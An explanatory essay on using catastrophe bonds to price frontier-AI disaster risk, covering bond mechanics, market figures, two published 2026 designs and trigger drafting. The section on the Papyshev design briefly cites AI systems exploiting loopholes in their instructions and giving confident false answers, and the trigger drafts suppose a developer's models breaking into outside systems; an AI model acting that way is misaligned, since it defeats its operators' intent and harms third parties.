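# Catastrophe bonds as a market price for the risk of AI disasters

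## How a catastrophe bond works and why its price might measure AI risk

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster, such as a hurricane above a certain strength, occurs during the bond's term. In exchange, they earn a higher yield than most other bonds offer. *How catastrophe bonds help manage climate risks* (Henry and North) traces the first issues to the 1990s, when Hurricane Andrew had driven some insurers out of business and the remaining insurers wanted to transfer part of their risk. Catastrophe bonds are the best-known kind of insurance-linked securities (ILS), investments whose returns depend on insurance losses.

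Investors will not buy such a bond unless the yield makes up for the chance of losing their money, so the yield partly reflects how likely and how costly they think the disaster is. This is why people are interested in bonds on disasters caused by frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Such a bond would raise money for victims and might also put a market price on a risk that nobody has managed to price any other way. A government that offered AI developers cover against catastrophic claims could then use the price to decide what to charge them.

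### The parties and the money

The sponsor is the party that buys protection through the bond. It is usually an insurer or a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), and sometimes a government. In the AI proposals, it is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

A separate company called a special purpose vehicle, often offshore, issues the bond instead of the sponsor. Investors pay their principal to the vehicle, which holds it as collateral in very safe assets, typically US Treasury bills according to the OECD's *Benefits and challenges of developing catastrophe bond markets in Asia*. The vehicle pays investors a coupon made up of the interest on the collateral and a regular premium from the sponsor.

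A catastrophe bond's full payout is held as collateral in advance, so it remains available after a very large catastrophe, when an ordinary reinsurer may fail. This would matter for AI too, because a disaster bad enough to trigger the bond might also bankrupt the developer that caused it.

Catastrophe bonds typically run for three to four years, according to the OECD. Andy Palmer of the reinsurer Swiss Re, cited in Patria.cz's *Z okraje do mainstreamu* (2026), says roughly 60% of deals run for three years. Reinsurance contracts usually last one year, and their prices jump after a bad season, so a sponsor that locks in a price for three years avoids some of those increases.

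A condition in the contract, called the trigger, determines whether the bond pays out and how much. An indemnity trigger is based on the sponsor's actual losses. A parametric trigger is based on a measurement, such as wind speed or earthquake magnitude. It allows faster payment but leaves basis risk, the chance that the payout does not match the actual loss. Mexico received $150 million from a parametric bond five weeks after the Chiapas earthquake of September 2017. Sponsors still prefer indemnity triggers, which accounted for 81% of the money raised in the first half of 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026* (2026).

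### One bond in a quiet year and in a disaster year

Suppose a Florida insurer sponsors a three-year bond of $100 million. The insurer can meet the first $500 million of hurricane claims in a year from its own funds and ordinary reinsurance, and the bond covers the next $100 million. This layer runs from $500 million, the attachment point, where the bond starts paying, to $600 million, the exhaustion point, where the cover is used up. The insurer is responsible for claims beyond $600 million.

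A specialist firm, the risk modeller, simulates many thousands of hurricane seasons. In 97% of them claims stay below $500 million and investors lose nothing. In 2% the claims use up half the layer, and in 1% they use up all of it. The average yearly loss to investors is therefore

0.02 × $50 million + 0.01 × $100 million = $2 million,

which is 2% of the principal. That figure is the expected loss. It differs from the chance of a disaster (here 3%) because it also takes in how much of the money each disaster would consume.

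No investor would risk $100 million just to break even on average, so the insurer agrees to pay $6 million a year, or 6% of principal. This is the spread, the yearly return above what the safe collateral earns. If Treasury bills yield 4%, investors collect 10% in total. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss, so here it is 6% divided by 2%, or three.

The table shows how the money moves over one year, in millions of dollars, assuming that any disaster happens at the end of the year, after investors have received the full coupon.

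| | Quiet year | Claims of $550 million | Claims of $600 million or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest on collateral, to investors | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Premium from the sponsor, to investors | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Payout from collateral, to the sponsor | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Principal left in the vehicle | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Investors' result for the year | +10 | −40 | −90 |

If three years pass without a payout to the insurer, the investors earn $30 million and get their $100 million back. In the middle case, the bond continues with $50 million of principal and pays its coupon on that smaller sum. In the last case, the bond ends. Over many such years, the insurer would pay $6 million a year and recover an average of $2 million a year. It accepts the difference because the $100 million arrives in the year when it might otherwise fail.

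These terms are ordinary. John Seo, co-founder of the fund manager Fermat Capital Management, said in Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026) that investors were getting about 6.5% above Treasuries, compared with a historical average of roughly 5%. Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (February 2026) reported a Swiss Re analysis that put the premium at about 5.2%. The outcome in the last column of the table has also occurred. When Hurricane Melissa crossed the Caribbean in October 2025, Jamaica received the full $150 million of a bond that the World Bank had arranged for it, and the investors lost that money.

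### The market and its buyers

Artemis, a trade publication that tracks catastrophe bonds, counted a record $25.6 billion of new bonds and related securities in 2025, which brought the total outstanding to $61.3 billion by year-end. In the first half of 2026, sponsors, twelve of them new to the market, issued almost $18 billion more in 83 deals. By late November, Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* page showed $22 billion issued that year and $67.6 billion outstanding. The five newest deals listed there ranged from $100 million to $475 million, so the bond in the example would be small.

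Catastrophe bond issuance is concentrated at certain times of year. Sponsors raised $6.9 billion in May 2026 alone. Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) reports that they raised only $948 million in the whole third quarter, the height of the hurricane season.

The buyers are mostly specialist ILS funds, hedge funds and other institutions. Seo says that endowments, family offices and life insurers are joining them, and some managers now sell catastrophe bond funds to retail clients. Fermat alone manages about $11 billion, equal to roughly a sixth of all the bonds outstanding. The bonds attract these investors because of their yield and because hurricanes do not follow the stock market. Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026) reports that a leading index of the bonds returned 7.7% a year from February 2002 to March 2026, with low correlation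 to other investments. US hurricanes remain the main risk, so most of the people who set prices in this market are experts on hurricanes.

### No bond on AI disasters yet

Public deal lists and the trade press show no catastrophe bond on disasters caused by AI up to December 2026, though a private deal could have escaped notice. Writers on the subject still treat the idea as a prospect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a research paper from the governance institute GovAI, lists catastrophe bonds among the instruments that might be needed to insure catastrophic AI risk. *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, a November 2026 article in Homeland Security News Wire, summarised a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling, saying that capital-market tools could become important as the technology and the incident data develop. Sponsors are also in no hurry to cover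 new kinds of disaster. Brad Adderley, a partner at the law firm Appleby who works on these deals, sees sponsors mixing property risks with cyber or specialty lines "rather than introducing entirely new perils".

The nearest thing on the market to a catastrophe bond for AI risk is probably a bond on cloud outages. Wells (2026), in *Parametrix places $35m cloud outage cat bond for Hannover Re*, describes a twelve-month, $35 million bond that pays out if Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud suffers sustained downtime. Because the trigger is downtime, the spread reflects everything that can take a cloud provider offline. An AI system might one day cause such an outage, but most of the possible causes have nothing to do with AI.

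A search for "AI catastrophe bonds" mostly turns up plans for a different product, bonds that cover data centres. Insurance Journal's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk* (2026) reported in April that the rating agency S&P Global expects insurable values of up to $30 billion at a single site. No insurer wants to hold that much risk alone. In the same article, Joe Peiser of the broker Aon predicted a first data-centre bond within twelve months. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* relays a Financial Times report of possible bonds with up to $1 billion of cover for one data centre or a group of them. Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* reports that brokers were still designing these bonds in late 2026.

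The disasters in question are earthquakes and hurricanes. Swiss Re estimates that more than 40% of US data-centre capacity is in zones of potentially significant tornado risk, and data centres are clustered in Texas and Virginia, where one storm could hit many buildings. Insurers plan separate vehicles for cyberattacks and business interruption. One of the products now in preparation, a fund of about $1 billion from Euler ILS Partners, is a sidecar, in which investors take a fixed share of an insurer's whole book of policies instead of buying a bond with a trigger. Even if these products succeed, an AI regulator could learn from their prices only what it costs to insure a data centre, not whether the models running inside it might cause a catastrophe elsewhere.

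### The premium nobody knows how to set

One reason to want a price on that second risk is that private insurance may be unable to cover it. Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from AI model errors, while specialist insurers estimate the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, conceded in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* highlights.

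Governments have often stepped in where private insurers stop, as the United States did for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a government carries such risks whether it wants to or not, because it cannot credibly promise to leave the victims of a major disaster without relief. He proposes making this arrangement explicit through a public indemnity programme, in which the government would meet developers' catastrophic liabilities. Developers above a certain scale of training would have to join and pay a fee for each training run in proportion to its risk. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance at the bottom, an industry pool above it, and federally backed reinsurance for the most extreme losses. Both proposals are still hypothetical in the United States. In October 2026, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*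 described the liability question as unresolved, with competing proposals in Congress unlikely to advance soon.

If such a programme did come about, someone would have to set the fee. The US government charged each nuclear plant a fixed rate multiplied by its maximum power output. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to be more careful about anything except the size of the plant they built. A comparable formula for AI might charge by the computing power used in training, so a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one that used as much.

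Setting a fee according to risk requires an estimate of that risk, and there is no record of losses to base one on. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests requiring insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as the federal government already does for terrorist attacks. This would build expertise, but an insurer would not lose money by pricing an imaginary policy wrongly. An agency could also make its own estimates, but Trout expects these to be costly and less well informed than the developers' private knowledge. He proposes regularly surveying experts, including developers, and using a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If most of the others answer honestly, each respondent does best by answering honestly too.

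### What an outside price would add

With a catastrophe bond, investors would estimate the risk instead of the agency. The OECD counts "efficient price discovery" among the benefits of catastrophe bonds, and Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, expect AI bonds to give reinsurers a tool for the same purpose. Investors have a stronger incentive to be accurate than an official, who loses nothing by setting a fee too low, or a developer, who gains by giving a low estimate for its own models. An investor who underestimates the risk accepts too small a spread and will, on average, lose money, while one who overestimates it misses out on coupons that better-informed rivals collect. Every buyer therefore has a reason to find out more than the others know, hire people who understand the models, and act on what they find. The spread at which the bond sells reflects this private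 research, and the agency can use it without being able to do the research itself.

The price also keeps changing after the sale. Suppose the $100 million bond has two years left, and evidence of a new danger leads investors to demand a spread of 8% instead of 6%. The bond still pays 6%, so a buyer will now offer only about $96 for each $100 of principal, to make up for earning two points too little in each of those years. Brokers regularly circulate indicative prices, whereas reinsurers mostly reprice once a year. An agency with access to the brokers' prices could notice within weeks that investors had become more worried about AI.

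Catastrophe bond prices measure hurricane risk fairly well. But the OECD warns that the bonds trade less than corporate bonds, and that trading declines in the storm season, so quoted prices can be out of date when the danger is greatest. An AI regulator would want a current price when the danger from AI is greatest.

The market also penalizes wrong estimates more slowly than the argument suggests. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 3%, a three-year bond has about a 91% chance of reaching the end of its term without a loss. An investor who had put the yearly chance at 0.3% would then seem as skilled as one who had put it at 3%, and this could continue for decades.

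It is harder to see where investors would get their own estimates of the risk. In the hurricane market, they start from the modeller's expected loss and argue about how much more than that they should receive. No modeller has a loss record for AI, and the hope is to infer the risk from the spread instead. Investors in an AI bond might know more than the agency does, or they might also be guessing, without access to what the developers privately know. Trout at least surveys the developers directly about the risk.

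If AI catastrophe bonds did not sell at plausible prices, a regulator could not tell from that alone whether investors saw a great danger or did not know how to measure it. Reti and Weil suggest in AI Frontiers that a failure to sell might mean the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but catastrophe bond investors also avoided wildfire risk for years because they considered it too hard to model, and they began to take it on in earnest only in 2025.

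## Published designs for AI catastrophe bonds

Two designs for AI catastrophe bonds came out in 2026. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil published one in January in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*. Weil is a law professor who studies liability for catastrophic AI risk. Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that works on quantifying AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the kind of measurement the design needs. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026), in the journal *Data & Policy*, proposes the other design.

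In both designs, the developer sponsors the bond, and independent auditors tell investors how carefully the developer works. Reti and Weil would tie the coupon to the audit result. Papyshev and colleagues would let the market set the yield and let each developer decide what counts as a disaster.

### A coupon that follows a safety score

Reti and Weil split the coupon into a base rate and a floating surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices and operational controls. A developer with a good score pays less for its cover. The index doesn't exist yet. Reti and Weil expect an industry consortium or a standards authority to build it from work already under way, such as the tests for dangerous capabilities that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute run. To make the bonds suitable for investors, developers would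 have to publish risk metrics and let in outside auditors. Regulators could also make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a developer's licence.

Reti and Weil give no formula for turning a score into percentage points, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer's bond pays a base rate of 8% and a surcharge of 2%, and a bad audit raises the surcharge to 5%, taking the spread from 10% to 13%. If investors agree that 13% is now the right spread, the bond still trades at about $100 for each $100 of principal, even though they consider the developer riskier. The price falls only if investors think the index has raised the surcharge too little. If they want 16% and the bond has two years left, they will pay about $95. An agency would therefore have to track the whole spread that investors require, because the price alone would miss any change in risk that the index had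 already captured.

The design is also somewhat circular. The case for a market price was that nobody could say how risky each developer was, but the index requires somebody to do so. If an auditor could score developers reliably, a government could base its fee on the score and skip the bond. A score only ranks developers, which partly answers this objection. It can show that one developer is more careful than another, but not whether the difference is worth half a point a year or five. In credit markets, agencies rank borrowers and investors decide what the ranks are worth. With a contractual surcharge, however, whoever writes the formula decides how much a bad audit costs, and investors decide only the general level of pricing.

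Researchers writing in Lawfare doubt that even insurers would price safety in this way. They expect liability insurers to base premiums for AI cover on crude measures such as firm size and industry sector, as cyber insurers do, because finer pricing is extremely difficult when loss data are scarce and soon out of date. Such premiums can keep an insurer solvent, but they don't fall when a developer spends more on safety. A surcharge written into the contract would reward that spending, provided that the index measured something that matters for safety. If the index mostly rewarded whatever is easiest to audit, developers would work on that instead.

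*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which also lists Weil among its many authors, is less optimistic about what bond prices can reveal (its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim). It argues that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits, because the product is complex, frontier developers know far more than the rest of the market, and someone must still do the costly work of assessing the risk before a bond can be issued. This is compatible with Reti and Weil's design, which makes audits part of the bond, but it lowers what a regulator can hope to save. The paper also suggests that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of frontier models, for example on biological weapons or offensive hacking. No private evaluator could produce those scores, and they would be an obvious input to the index.

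### How much cover the developers could buy

To estimate the size of the market, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year, equivalent to one total loss every fifty years. They then apply a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, on the grounds that investors ask for more when a risk is new or hard to model. Their formula is

yearly payment = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss),

which gives 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% at the low end and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14% at the high end.

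This calculation adds the expected loss one time too many. The market usually defines the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss, so multiples of 4 to 6 give a spread of 8% to 12%. The error may come from inconsistent use of the word "spread". Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* defines the multiple as how many times the expected loss investors receive "in terms of spread". But in a report on the last quarter of 2022, Artemis used "spread" for the coupon minus the expected loss. Anyone who combines the two definitions will multiply the expected loss by the multiple and then add the expected loss again.

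A payment of 10% to 14% on an expected loss of 2% is a multiple of 5 to 7, which would be expensive even when investors are nervous. The average multiple in 2023 was 4.54, which Artemis reported as the highest in more than twenty years.

The amount of cover depends on what developers might be willing to pay. Reti and Weil reason that frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so each could perhaps afford a premium of about $10 million. Five developers would then pay $50 million in total. The table shows the cover this would buy under each version of the formula.

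| | Lower spread | Higher spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss added on top | 10%: $500 million | 14%: $357 million |
| Usual multiple | 8%: $625 million | 12%: $417 million |

The correction raises the cover, but it matters more to someone estimating the expected loss from a bond's price. If a bond sold at a spread of 12% and the right multiple was 5, the usual definition would give an expected loss of 2.4%, while Reti and Weil's formula would give 2%. A government that used the 2% figure to set the charge for its own cover would collect a sixth too little.

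The 2% is a larger source of uncertainty. Reti and Weil assumed it themselves, and they acknowledge that the true probability is highly uncertain. Artemis cautions that even a specialist modeller's expected loss is only an interpretation of the risk. The multiple is also an assumption, so the 10% to 14% only illustrates what a bond might cost and contains no information from investors.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) think that bond markets, like insurers, will probably need loss data that barely exist for AI, so they propose that insurers price hypothetical disasters instead. In the US Treasury's 2026 exercise, terrorism insurers had to estimate what they would pay if a hijacked cargo plane exploded over data centres in Virginia while malware attacked a large cloud provider. A similar exercise for AI could help a modeller estimate one of the two parts of expected loss, the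 amount of damage if a given disaster happens. It would not supply the other part, the chance of that disaster, because insurers in these exercises estimate only the losses from a scenario.

Even $500 million would be a small amount of cover for a catastrophe. Private insurers provide about that much as the first layer of the US scheme for nuclear accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the next layer, which the nuclear industry covers collectively before the government steps in, at about $13 billion. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence. At their prices, that would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year, compared with $50 million at the start.

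The calculation also uses all five developers' premiums to support one pool of collateral. Investors would price the chance that any of the five causes a disaster, so only the index would distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. That is a serious limitation for an agency that has to charge each developer a separate fee. Five separate bonds would give five market prices, but a $10 million premium would then buy each developer only $71 million to $100 million of cover.

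### Whether a failed sale is informative

Reti and Weil suggest that a failed sale is evidence of high risk. How much a regulator should infer from one depends on how often such a bond would fail to sell even if the risk were low.

Suppose a regulator initially thinks a high risk and a low risk are equally likely, and that a bond offered at 12% would fail to sell nine times out of ten if the risk were high. If the bond would fail only two times out of ten when the risk is low, a failed sale raises the regulator's probability of a high risk from 50% to 82%. But if most investors avoid unfamiliar products, the bond might fail seven times out of ten even when the risk is low, and a failed sale would then raise the probability only to 56%.

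The first AI bonds would probably be closer to the 56% case. Investors could turn them down because the trigger was untested or the deal was too small to justify weeks of research. Reti and Weil point out that a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably hit AI shares as well, so investors would lose money at an especially bad time. They suggest some buyers could offset this by betting against technology stocks, but that hedge costs money, which is another reason to ask for a higher spread.

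A regulator could learn more by changing how the bonds are sold. If the sponsor raised the spread in steps until buyers appeared, the regulator would see a price instead of a refusal. If several developers offered bonds with the same trigger and terms on the same day, the novelty would affect all the bonds equally, so investors who refused only one would be expressing a view about its developer.

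### Triggers written by the developer

Papyshev and colleagues set aside the debate about existential risk and focus on "rogue" behaviour by current systems, meaning a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or seriously misleading results. Their examples include systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions and systems that keep giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Some of the harms they discuss are small. In one case, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 after its Gemini model wrongly identified a man as the owner of a betting site. A loss of that size doesn't require a catastrophe bond, and a regulator could learn little about catastrophes from the yield on a bond covering such events. The structure could still work with a much more demanding trigger.

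In this design, the collateral goes directly to the victims if the trigger is met. One objection is that a developer could set aside the money itself instead of paying investors for cover. An ordinary insurer can offer cheap cover because it pools many separate risks, but a fully collateralised bond for one developer does no pooling. Papyshev and colleagues reply that pooling works poorly for rare and severe events anyway, and that the bond guarantees compensation when an insurer might be insolvent.

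Each developer writes its own trigger before the sale. The argument is that a regulator's fixed list of disasters would soon be obsolete, because even developers cannot foresee everything their systems might do. Writing a trigger also forces a developer to state what it thinks could go wrong. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to discourage triggers that are too lenient, narrow or vague by demanding a higher yield or refusing to buy.

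They do not expect investors to understand AI well enough to do this alone. Accredited auditors would rate both the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would compare yields across bonds with different ratings. This makes the design practical, but it also makes bond prices less likely to reflect original research by investors. If most investors follow the ratings, yields will largely reflect the auditors' opinions.

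The developer would pay the auditors, who might then give generous ratings to keep a client. Papyshev and colleagues propose several protections:

- A neutral body assigns auditors in rotation from an approved pool, so developers cannot shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors may not sell consulting to the developers they rate or accept fees that depend on a successful sale.
- An oversight board reviews a random selection of reports and penalises bias or incompetence.

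These rules would help with the conflict of interest, but they would not help an honest auditor who lacks a way to measure the risk. Papyshev and colleagues describe the auditor's task in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, auditors certify that a developer manages risk well and do not predict future events. In another, they assess the average and the variability of a system's impact, which are the two numbers that determine the chance of a payout in the paper's model.

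### The return an investor requires

In the model, an investor has one unit of money and puts all of it into either a safe asset or the bond. The safe asset returns r for certain, where r includes the original money, so r = 1.04 means interest of 4%. With probability p, the trigger is met and the bond investor loses everything. Otherwise the bond returns R. The goal is to find the R that makes the investor indifferent between the two.

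The answer depends on how much the investor dislikes risk. Papyshev and colleagues measure the investor's satisfaction with an amount of money w by the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw).

Utility is zero when w is zero, and it rises with w but flattens out, never reaching 1. An extra dollar therefore matters less to someone who already has many. The number a measures risk aversion, and the curve flattens sooner when a is higher.

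The safe asset gives a utility of 1 − exp(−ar). The bond gives zero with probability p and 1 − exp(−aR) with probability 1 − p. The investor is indifferent when

(1 − p)(1 − exp(−aR)) = 1 − exp(−ar).

Multiplying out the left side and rearranging gives

exp(−aR) = (exp(−ar) − p) / (1 − p),

and taking logarithms gives the required return:

R = −(1/a) ln[(exp(−ar) − p) / (1 − p)].

This has a solution only if p is smaller than exp(−ar). Utility never reaches 1, so the bond's expected utility stays below 1 − p however high its return. Once p reaches exp(−ar), that ceiling is no higher than the utility of the safe asset, and the investor will refuse the bond at any yield.

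If the safe return is 4% and there is a 2% chance of losing everything, an investor who did not mind risk would want 2.1 percentage points more than the safe return, just enough to match it on average. With a = 1, the investor would want 3.8 points more, and with a = 3, 19.4 points more. The next table gives the extra return for other probabilities, in percentage points.

| Chance of a payout | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
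| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| 2% | 3.8 | 7.7 | 19.4 |
| 4% | 7.9 | 17.3 | 77.4 |
| Chance at which no yield is enough | 35% | 12.5% | 4.4% |

Yields rise with risk in every column, but a regulator who saw an extra return of about 8 points could not tell which column to use. It could mean a 4% chance of disaster and fairly relaxed investors, a 2% chance and more cautious ones, or a 1% chance and very cautious ones. The regulator observes only the yield, which depends on both a and p, and so cannot work out a. Similarly, a bond that nobody will buy at any yield (the last row) implies a chance of disaster above 35% if a = 1, but only above 4.4% if a = 3.

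The columns differ partly because the model assumes that investors put all their money into one bond, whereas a real fund would hold a small amount of each. In this model, an investor who puts a fraction f of their money into the bond and the rest into the safe asset requires the return that the same formula gives with a × f in place of a. The investor with a = 3 who wanted 19.4 points for risking everything would want only 2.3 points for risking 5% of their money. That is little more than the break-even figure. It is a multiple of about 1.2, well below the 2 to 5 that Reti and Weil take from past catastrophe bonds, so real investors evidently want to be paid for something that this model leaves out.

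### Safer systems and narrower triggers

Papyshev and colleagues use the model to argue that the market would reward safety and openness. They describe an AI system's impact as a random number, with negative values for harm. Investors believe that it follows a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and a width that depends on a number s. The bond pays out if the impact falls to a threshold τ or below, where τ is negative. With the logistic distribution they use, the chance of a payout is

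p = 1 / (1 + exp((μ − τ)/s)).

The first proposition is that the required return falls when μ rises. If μ = 1, τ = −3 and s = 1, the chance of a payout is 1.8%. If the developer makes the system safer and investors raise μ to 2, the chance falls to 0.67%, so investors accept a lower yield.

The second proposition is that the required return rises with uncertainty, s, as long as the threshold lies below the mean, because a wider distribution makes very bad outcomes more likely. Narrowing s from 1 to 0.8 in the example also reduces the chance of a payout to 0.67%. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that a developer can lower its costs by disclosing more and making its systems easier to interpret, even if the systems do not change.

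This holds if disclosure leaves investors' average expectation unchanged, but it may not. Suppose a developer publishes test results that reduce uncertainty slightly, from s = 1 to s = 0.9, but show that the system is worse than investors believed, so that μ falls from 1 to 0. The chance of a payout then rises from 1.8% to 3.4%. A developer that expects its results to have this effect will save money by keeping them private, so an agency would have to require disclosure rather than rely on the bond market to encourage it.

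The formula also shows a problem with letting developers write their own triggers. The chance of a payout depends on the distance between μ and τ, so lowering the threshold τ from −3 to −4 has the same effect as raising μ from 1 to 2. A developer can therefore get the lower yield by making its system safer or, usually more easily, by writing a trigger that covers fewer disasters.

In Papyshev and colleagues' model, investors lose money only when the bond pays out. This implies that investors would favor a narrow trigger that almost never pays, although Papyshev and colleagues expect them to penalize it. Investors have good reason to dislike vague wording, which could lead to an unexpected loss or a long dispute, but a precise trigger that excludes most of the harm is attractive to both them and the developer. The victims, who would bear the losses, take no part in the sale. An auditor could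 lower the trigger's rating for covering too little, but that would make the bond more attractive to an investor who understood the rating.

For a $100 million bond and investors with a = 2, narrowing the trigger until the chance of a payout fell from 2% to 1% would save the developer about $4 million a year. A regulator comparing the developer with a rival would see a lower yield and might conclude that the developer's models were safer. To make the yields comparable, the regulator would have to require the same trigger in every developer's bond.

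## Writing a trigger for an AI disaster

A regulator could require the same trigger in every developer's bond only after someone had written one that works. Existing catastrophe bonds use four kinds of trigger, which base the payout on the sponsor's own losses, the whole insurance industry's losses, a measurement of the event, or the losses that a computer model estimates from such measurements. No AI bond exists yet, so the one-sentence drafts below are illustrations with invented thresholds.

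- Own losses: the bond covers damages that courts order the developer to pay for harm caused by its AI models, from $500 million up to $600 million.
- Industry losses: the bond pays in full if an independent data firm finds that one event caused by frontier AI has cost insurers more than $5 billion.
- Measured event: the bond pays in full if a national cybersecurity agency confirms that the developer's models entered the systems of three or more outside organisations without permission within twelve months.
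- Modelled losses: the bond pays in full if an agreed model, run on the confirmed facts of a cyberattack by the developer's models, estimates losses above $500 million for a fixed list of companies.

### What each kind of trigger gives up

An own-loss trigger pays according to the sponsor's actual losses, so it leaves the sponsor with little basis risk, but it is slow. A hurricane insurer must first verify its policyholders' claims, and an AI developer would have to wait for the courts. Reti and Weil, in AI Frontiers, expect a trigger based on court awards to be accurate but to leave victims without compensation and investors in doubt for a long time. Victims also face basis risk, because developers are not automatically liable for every harm that involves AI. A court could accept that a disaster happened and still find that the developer owes nothing.

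Investors would have to worry about the developer's conduct too. Once damages pass $500 million, the next $100 million comes out of the collateral, so the developer has less reason to contest it. The OECD cites mixed evidence on whether sponsors of ordinary catastrophe bonds become careless in this way. Two studies found that investors in new bonds did not charge extra for this risk, while three others reported signs of the problem.

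With an industry-loss trigger, nobody has to prove which developer was responsible. Reti and Weil point out that this also weakens the incentive to be safe, because all developers share the cost of one developer's failure. The total insured loss also depends on how insurers classify their claims. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and they note that the same loss can count as a cyber incident, a professional error, a crime or an AI event. Some insurers are also writing AI exclusions into their policies, and a standard set for US liability insurance took effect in January 2026. If these exclusions spread, insured losses from AI could fall while the damage grows, and the bond would become less likely to pay.

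A measured trigger is the fastest, as the Mexican earthquake bond showed, but it can leave large losses uncovered. Hurricane Odile caused more than $1 billion of losses in Baja California in September 2014, but investors in another Mexican bond kept their money because the storm's central pressure never fell below the 932 millibars in the contract. Measurements can also be disputed. The OECD reports that after Odile, and again after Hurricane Patricia in 2015, storm chasers produced pressure readings that differed from the official ones, which caused a three-month delay.

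A modelled-loss trigger bases the payout on a model's estimate of the damage. After a storm, an independent calculation agent feeds the recorded data into a model that the parties chose before the sale. This avoids the wait for real claims, but any error in the model carries over to the payout. Hurricane Sandy hit Jamaica, Haiti and the Bahamas hard in 2012, but none of them received a payout from the Caribbean insurance pool they belonged to. The modelled loss was too low for two of the countries, and the third lay outside the modelled wind field.

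The AI version of this trigger is probably the hardest to write, and Reti and Weil do not discuss one. Hurricane modellers know roughly how much damage a given wind speed does to a given roof. For an AI cyberattack, the developer and the investors would first have to agree on a model of how damage spreads from one company to the next.

### Who verifies the event, and when

Any type of trigger has to rest on facts that an outside party can check. Hurricane bonds rely on bodies such as the US National Hurricane Center, which has no stake in the payout. Most of the evidence about what an AI model did is in the developer's logs. The contract would have to give an independent investigator access to those logs and require the developer to keep copies somewhere its models cannot reach. Hurricane bonds once had a similar problem. The OECD notes that wind gauges used to fail or have to be switched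 off in the most extreme gusts, so the only readings came from places that had escaped the strongest winds.

The investigator also has to show that AI caused the loss. Leung and colleagues observe that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed, or merely part of the background. For example, criminals might use a model to write malware that they could have written themselves in another week. If any contribution from AI triggers the bond, it will soon cover most cybercrime, because most programmers now use AI. If the bond pays only when the model acted without human instructions, the investigator's job is simpler, but the bond won't cover an attack by a terrorist who built a weapon with a model's help. A middle option is to ask whether the loss would have happened without the model. This test is closest to what people mean by an AI disaster, but it is also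 the most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

The sponsor must not be able to cause the event, hide it or choose its date. If the developer received the payout under the measured-event draft, it could make $100 million from three break-ins that did almost no harm. Sending the money to the victims instead, as Papyshev and colleagues propose, removes that temptation, but the developer would still be tempted to hide an incident because disclosure brings lawsuits and bad publicity. A developer that discovered a break-in shortly before the bond matured could keep quiet until investors had their money back.

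The last requirement is that the answer arrives before the collateral has to go back to investors. If a disaster happens in the thirtieth month of a three-year bond and the lawsuit takes five years, the judgment comes four and a half years after the bond should have ended. Contracts can allow for some delay, but usually not that much. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, for example, permitted extensions of up to twelve months. If a developer kept paying a spread of 6% on $100 million during the four-and-a-half-year delay, it would pay an extra $27 million.

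### Escrow first, then a court

Reti and Weil think the most practical design in the near term may combine a measured trigger with a court finding. When an investigator confirms one of the technical failures named in the contract, the collateral moves into escrow, an account that neither side can touch. It stays there until a court decides whether the developer is liable, even if the bond's end date passes first. If the developer is liable, the money goes out as compensation; otherwise, the investors presumably get it back.

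This handles false alarms well, because investors would lose some time but no principal after three harmless break-ins. It also lets the parties use a broad technical trigger without frightening buyers, since the court can correct it later.

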